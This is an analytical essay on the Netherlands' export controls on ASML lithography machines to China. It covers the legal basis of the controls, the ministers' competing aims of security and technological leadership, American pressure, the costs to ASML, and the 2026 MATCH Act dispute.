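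Both judgments support the first goal, but the Court did not say in either that a state may restrict exports to avoid dependence or to stay ahead of competitors. An older case, Campus Oil (1984), gives some support for restrictions to avoid dependence. It concerned an Irish rule that made importers buy part of their petrol from a state-owned refinery. The Court accepted that a minimum supply of oil is a matter of public security, because a country cannot function without it, and that a rule with this purpose may also serve economic aims. The Court was much stricter in Xella (2023). Hungary had blocked the takeover of a company that dug gravel, sand and clay, and the Court did not accept the local supply of building materials as a fundamental interest of society.

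Chips are more like the oil in Campus Oil than the gravel in Xella, so a government could plausibly defend a measure that secures their supply. But the Irish rule in Campus Oil directly affected supply, while the Dutch order could at best prevent a dependence that might arise years later if Chinese chipmakers became dominant. Both cases also concerned restrictions within the EU, and the Court may allow states more room when they control exports to countries outside it.

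Technological leadership is the hardest aim to justify on security grounds, because the EU Court of Justice has long held that purely economic aims cannot justify restrictions on free movement. If Schreinemacher meant the Dutch technological lead when she mentioned unspecified "other" long-term security interests in the explanatory note, she would have had to show how losing that lead would endanger security.

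This probably does not make the order unlawful, since the military argument is enough to justify it if the facts are strong enough. A legal problem is more likely to arise over a single licence. In March 2023 Schreinemacher wrote that officials assess the risk that an export endangers "one or more" of the three goals. Taken literally, this means they could advise against a sale that carries no military risk, on the grounds that it might weaken the Dutch lead. The Regulation requires member states to take all relevant considerations into account when they decide on a licence, including international obligations, sanctions, foreign and security policy, end use and the risk of diversion. That list is not exhaustive, but a company that lost a sale only because of technological leadership would have a good argument in court.

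In the China debate, Schreinemacher said that the order rested on the WTO's exception for national security. She stressed that such measures must be necessary and proportionate and disturb trade as little as possible, and that the exceptions were no "blank cheque". The treaty on trade in goods is more lenient about necessity, because it lets a state act as it "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. But it allows this only in certain circumstances, such as trade that supplies a military establishment or an emergency in international relations, and these do not include a wish to keep a competitor behind.

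In November 2024 Dassen asked her successor, Reinette Klever, whether she agreed that export controls are not meant for economic purposes. In her reply, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2024), Klever wrote that export control serves to strengthen (inter)national security and to prevent unwanted end use, and that the measures have an economic side effect. This comes close to agreeing, though she did not say yes. Her answer fits the legal basis better than Schreinemacher's framework because it does not name technological leadership as a purpose of the controls. When Dassen asked how she would keep ASML from becoming a pawn in the American contest with China, she answered with industrial policy, including a European chip strategy and a possible revision of the Chips Act.

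### Whether controls protect the Dutch lead

Controls could protect ASML's lead by keeping its know-how from competitors, and the order covers software and technology as well as machines. But controls could also weaken that lead by reducing the sales that fund ASML's research and by giving Chinese chipmakers that cannot buy from ASML a strong reason to help Chinese suppliers improve. Peter Wennink told Bloomberg in January 2023, a few weeks before Schreinemacher announced the controls, that if the Chinese could not get the machines, they would eventually develop their own.

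Schreinemacher did not take up this argument in either letter or in the China debate. She came closest in March, when she said the cabinet had chosen the controls as precisely, even "surgically", as possible, to avoid unnecessary disruption and to take account of fair competition between countries. Keeping the list short limits lost sales but does much less to reduce the incentive, because a Chinese chipmaker that cannot count on the best Dutch machines may well doubt that it can count on the next-best ones.

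Sales to China rose at first, from 14% of ASML's machine sales in 2022 to 29% in 2023, as the company filled older orders, mostly for machines that needed no Dutch licence. A loss of research money is therefore very unlikely to have hurt ASML in the first year.

Two news reports from 2025 add evidence for Wennink's prediction. The Financial Times reported in September that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. The machine was designed for chips of the 28-nanometre generation, well behind ASML's best, though SMIC hoped to make finer ones with repeated exposures. Reuters reported in December that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

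Schreinemacher's order cannot have caused all of this. China was paying for its own lithography research long before 2023, and it had never been able to buy an EUV machine. The immersion machine is a more direct test of the order's effect, because she put that class of equipment under licence, but Chinese companies had been trying to build one for years. The order very probably gave SMIC a stronger reason to try a domestic machine that it would otherwise have considered too poor.

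According to Reuters, former ASML engineers worked on the Shenzhen prototype, and the team used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. A licence requirement for new DUV machines would not have stopped the engineers or most of the old parts. Knowledge security may therefore matter more for the third goal than the list of restricted machines.

If the controls hold back Chinese chipmaking by five years, that would help a government worried about weapons, but it is much less clear how it would help ASML keep its technological lead. ASML was already many years ahead of its Chinese competitors in 2023, while it was still selling Chinese chipmakers nearly everything except EUV machines.

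## Weighing security against trade, ASML and American pressure

Schreinemacher ranked her aims most clearly in the Tweede Kamer debate of 21 December 2022, when Koekkoek asked whose interests the controls served. Schreinemacher agreed that the Netherlands had to make its own assessment. She said that security and economic interests can sometimes coincide, but that security comes first in the end.

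A minister can hold that view and still protect trade wherever security allows. But the ranking leaves open how much trade she would give up for a given gain in security. It is also hard to violate, because she counted technological leadership among the goals of security policy, so a sale that helped ASML stay ahead could count as serving security. A few days earlier, Hammelburg and Sjoerdsma had asked what the Netherlands would get in return for limiting its exports, and whether that was proportionate. Her reply of 20 December, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma* (2022), answers neither question.

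### The common European basket

A month before the debate, on 22 November, she had put more weight on trade, warning the Tweede Kamer that EU countries might pool their interests and then give DUV technology away to the United States.

She did not explain what the others might want in exchange. One possibility is relief from the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law that subsidises green technology. She was due to discuss the law with her EU colleagues that Friday. A concession on Dutch machines might seem a small loss to countries that do not make them. Schreinemacher hinted at this when she said Germany is part of the ASML "ecosystem" but does not have the technology itself.

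EU law allowed Schreinemacher to negotiate alone. When Laurens Dassen asked whether the Dutch would have a stronger position in a European negotiation, she answered that export control is a national power, so the European Commission could not act for her (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen*, 2022). She still wanted EU countries to take the same line.

But a country that negotiates alone can also make concessions. At a meeting with the United States on 27 January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, according to Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023). The governments published few details, so outsiders cannot tell what the Netherlands received in return. A European negotiation might have produced broader restrictions, as Schreinemacher feared, or narrower ones, as Koekkoek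 hoped.

### The NRC and Buitenhof interviews

Schreinemacher was most combative in her NRC interview of 18 November 2022. She said that the Netherlands would not copy the American measures one-to-one and that the United States could not simply impose such changes, "because the Americans need us too", in WorldECR's translation. She said the Netherlands had important companies and would not easily give up its negotiating room. She also said that the two governments had been talking intensively about export restrictions for two years and might reach a deal within a few months.

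The Americans needed ASML because chipmakers such as Intel depend on its EUV machines, but Schreinemacher understated what Washington could do without Dutch consent. American law already covered some goods made abroad with American technology, and the rules of October 2022 had extended that coverage. ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego.

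On 15 January 2023, two days before Rutte met President Biden, Schreinemacher said on the television programme Buitenhof that the Netherlands would not summarily accept the American rules, according to the South China Morning Post's *Netherlands won’t summarily agree to US export restrictions on China*. She argued that the October rules had changed the playing field. Silicon UK's *Dutch Minister Queries Compliance Over US Chinese Export Controls* quotes her as saying that the Americans could not press the Dutch for two years and then expect them to "sign on the dotted line".

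She largely agreed with the Americans. She said they had "justified worries" about advanced chips ending up in military applications or being used against the Netherlands, and about relying too much on Asia, which makes 80% of such chips. Reliance on Asia is a weak argument for restricting sales to China, because most of those chips come from Taiwan and South Korea. The agreement with the United States and Japan followed twelve days later.

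### Where the "surgical" line fell

To reconcile security with trade, Schreinemacher announced a "surgical" list to the Tweede Kamer in March 2023. It would cover the few machines that mattered most for advanced chips and leave companies free to sell the rest.

For lithography, the limit on feature size in the Staatscourant text corresponds to a numerical aperture of at least about 1.07. ASML's immersion machines all meet it because they reach 1.35, so the limit of 1.50 nanometres on alignment error determines which of them need a licence. ASML gives an alignment error of 1.4 nanometres for its NXT:2000i and 1.6 for the older NXT:1980Di. The NXT:2000i and its successors, such as the 2050i and 2100i, needed a Dutch licence from September 2023, but the 1970i and 1980i series did not.

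This was good for ASML, but it is doubtful that the line followed the security risk as closely as the word "surgical" suggests. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began mass production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018 without EUV, very probably using mostly machines of the 1980 generation. Three days before the Dutch order took effect, the Chinese company Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. If the order was meant to keep China from making such chips, it exempted machines capable of making them.

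### What the order cost

The paperwork for each of the first applications costs roughly €8,000 to €14,000, according to estimates in the explanatory note. An immersion machine sells for tens of millions of euros, so a single refusal would cost ASML far more than all the paperwork.

Before the order, people on both sides of the argument expected modest losses. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that favoured Dutch controls, argued in *Export Controls Give ASML and the Netherlands an Opportunity to Lead* (2022) that ASML and ASM International, a Dutch maker of deposition equipment, could keep most of their Chinese sales even under the American rules. ASML said in its *Announcement* of 28 January 2023 that its business in China was mostly in mature chips and that it could not yet judge the medium and long-term effects. A spokesperson added that the company did not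 expect a material effect on its 2023 outlook, according to Bits&Chips' *Export controls won’t affect bottom line this year, says ASML*.

That forecast held. The South China Morning Post's *Dutch lithography gear giant ASML expects steady China sales in 2023* reported that Peter Wennink expected sales to mainland China to stay at about their 2022 level. China's share of machine sales doubled. The controls began to cost ASML money in 2024. On 1 January, the company announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for 2050i and 2100i machines, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. Later that month, it estimated that the Dutch and American rules together would affect 10 to 15% of its China sales, based on 2023 figures. That would be very roughly €0.6 billion to €1 billion a year.

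ASML, which had sales of more than €27 billion in 2023, could bear this cost and called it immaterial for that year. While preparing the order, Schreinemacher therefore never had to show whether she would still put security first if the cost to ASML were large.

### China's warning

China could retaliate in other areas, so the Netherlands risked losing more than sales of the listed machines. On 20 March 2023, Het Financieele Dagblad reported a warning from the Chinese ambassador, Tan Jian, under a headline that called the Dutch measure an "ASML boycott". The parliamentary committee for foreign trade asked Schreinemacher to respond.

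In her letter of 21 April to the Tweede Kamer, Schreinemacher wrote that the ambassador's statements were his own responsibility. She added that the cabinet valued respectful and constructive communication and was raising its concerns on that point. She put trade between the Netherlands and China at €73 billion in 2021 and expected the Chinese market to remain an important source of income for Dutch companies, so the Netherlands would keep explaining its reasons to China.

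The €73 billion trade figure is a poor measure of what the order put at risk, because most of it was Dutch imports from China, and ASML's machine sales there came to about €2 billion that year. The figure better indicates how much room China had to respond. Schreinemacher used it to argue for dialogue, and nothing in the letter suggests that she considered changing the order.

She had also declined to estimate the consequences beforehand. In December, Hammelburg and Sjoerdsma asked what reactions she expected from China and how export restrictions would affect Chinese military power. She would not speculate about reactions and otherwise referred them to the principles of the policy. They also asked about the complaint China had just filed against the United States at the World Trade Organization, and whether the Netherlands could expect one too. She replied that WTO rules contain exceptions,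 including one for national security, and that states base export controls on them. These exceptions offer a possible legal defence but do not prevent retaliation outside the WTO, such as the Chinese licence requirements for gallium and germanium that followed in July 2023.

### American pressure and the Dutch assessment

Schreinemacher consistently said that the Netherlands made its own assessment, but many observers doubted that this fully explained its decisions. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch slap further restrictions on chip technology exports* (2023) described the March decision as an apparent response to American pressure. A commentary in Innovation Origins, a Dutch technology news site, called the measure short-sighted, hypocritical and counterproductive, and said that it exposed Europe's weakness. In November 2022, by contrast, Bloomberg had taken her remarks in parliament as evidence of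 Dutch resistance to Washington, in an article carried by SupplyChainBrain as *Dutch Resist U.S. Call to Ban More Chip Equipment Sales to China* (2022).

The order of events favours the first reading. In November Schreinemacher said that a deal with the Americans might be a few months away. On 20 December she wrote that changes of policy were "not at issue at this moment". That may have been literally true, but it told members of parliament less than she had already told NRC. The agreement came 38 days later. In the March letter she gave technological developments as the first reason for new controls, then wrote that talks with international partners "also" showed that specific national measures were necessary.

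It is unclear how talks could show this. The partners may have shared intelligence, as Clingendael Spectator says the Americans did before the Dutch halted EUV sales in 2019. That would fit an independent assessment, because the Dutch could have judged the new information for themselves. But the letter is also consistent with talks that produced a commitment the Netherlands then had to carry out.

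Schreinemacher could point out that the cabinet adopted its framework for chip exports in December 2020, long before the American rules. But by her own account, intensive talks with the Americans began at about that time. This makes the date weaker evidence that the cabinet acted independently, though it does not prove that the talks influenced the framework.

Schreinemacher had told Dassen in November that the economic motives Koekkoek suspected were possible. She wrote that export control decisions touch several interests because chip technology is central to technological leadership. Wennink complained to NRC that American toolmakers had benefited from the EUV restriction and earned more than 25% of their revenue in China, against 15% for ASML, according to Caixin's *ASML Chief Pushes Back on Chip Gear Export Restrictions to China* (2022).

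The American companies do not make lithography machines, so they could not take over ASML's EUV sales. But a factory without EUV has to repeat exposures, which requires more of the deposition and etching equipment that the American companies sell. After October 2022 they were also losing Chinese sales and had an obvious interest in similar limits on Dutch and Japanese competitors. But any government that wanted its controls to work would have asked for the same limits, because buyers could otherwise get equipment elsewhere. Commercial motives in Washington do not make the Dutch security argument wrong, but they make it more important that the Dutch had their own evidence, and Schreinemacher published none.

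She also rejected the idea that the Americans were coercing the Netherlands. The EU has an anti-coercion instrument, a law that lets it respond when another country uses economic pressure to force a policy on a member state. The House voted down a motion from Volt on the subject, and Schreinemacher did not think the instrument applied to ASML's case, according to the Dutch technology site IO+. She could hardly have claimed coercion without undermining her order, which had to rest on Dutch public security.

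American pressure most likely largely determined whether and when the Netherlands would control DUV, while the Dutch determined the form of the controls and much of their scope. Schreinemacher's letters and answers contain no evidence that the Dutch planned to control DUV before the American request. But the Dutch order did not copy the American rules. It named no country, required a judgement on each application and did not restrict ASML's second-best immersion machines.

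### Taking over the American line in 2024

For the most advanced Chinese factories, that last exemption held for less than seven weeks. On 17 October 2023 the US government in effect overrode the Dutch decision by extending its own rules to the NXT:1970i and 1980i, on the grounds that they contain American technology. The limits applied only to a small number of factories that make advanced chips, and IO+ noted that other Chinese buyers could still order the 1980i.

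In September 2024, Reinette Klever extended the Dutch licence requirement to the same machines, using the American range for the alignment error, above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. ASML called this a technical change, since the company would now request these export licences from the Dutch government instead of the American one.

Klever described the balance much as Schreinemacher had. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America* (2024), she told two VVD members that security interests weigh most heavily and that the cabinet tries to disturb the market as little as possible. She insisted that the measure served only to control exports, not to restrict them. On paper, that is true of a licence requirement, but it can also restrict exports, as it did when ASML partly lost a licence the previous winter. She left it to ASML to explain the effect on its business.

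On the same day, Klever answered Hirsch and Thijssen of the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, who had asked about reports that China was threatening to shut ASML out of its market and whether the United States and American companies would profit from further restrictions. She said in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Hirsch en Thijssen* (2024) that the Netherlands makes its own decisions on grounds of national security. She said nothing about American profits, so she conceded less than Schreinemacher had in November 2022.

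### The MATCH Act

In 2026 the Dutch government clashed openly with Washington over a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware). Sjoerdsma, who had questioned Schreinemacher about proportionality in 2022 and was by then minister for foreign trade, explained the bill on 15 June in the Tweede Kamer's *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026). The bill would press allies to adopt controls on whole countries, including China, under which every application would be refused by default. It would also restrict maintenance, even of machines already delivered. If allies did not follow within a set period, the United States could impose the limits on their exports itself.

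Sjoerdsma opposed this reach into other countries' exports. He defended the Dutch approach as country-neutral and, in Schreinemacher's word, surgical. He said national security is decisive in export control, but also warned that broad measures could significantly reduce chip equipment companies' revenue and weaken their market position. He did not explain why the extra restrictions would do little for security, the point that should matter most if security is decisive.

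This time the costs could be large, with up to $9 billion in sales at risk according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML has called the MATCH Act a bad idea that would speed up China's development of its own equipment, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and sought support in Europe, appearing alongside President Macron in Paris. The Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress, The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reported on 3 December. Koekkoek had recommended a joint front with France in 2022, when Schreinemacher was worried about what might happen to DUV in a common basket.

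The MATCH Act was close to passing in early December 2026. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval congressional leaders needed to add the act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act's rules on maintenance, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned outright from doing so. Allies would have 150 days to bring their controls into line.
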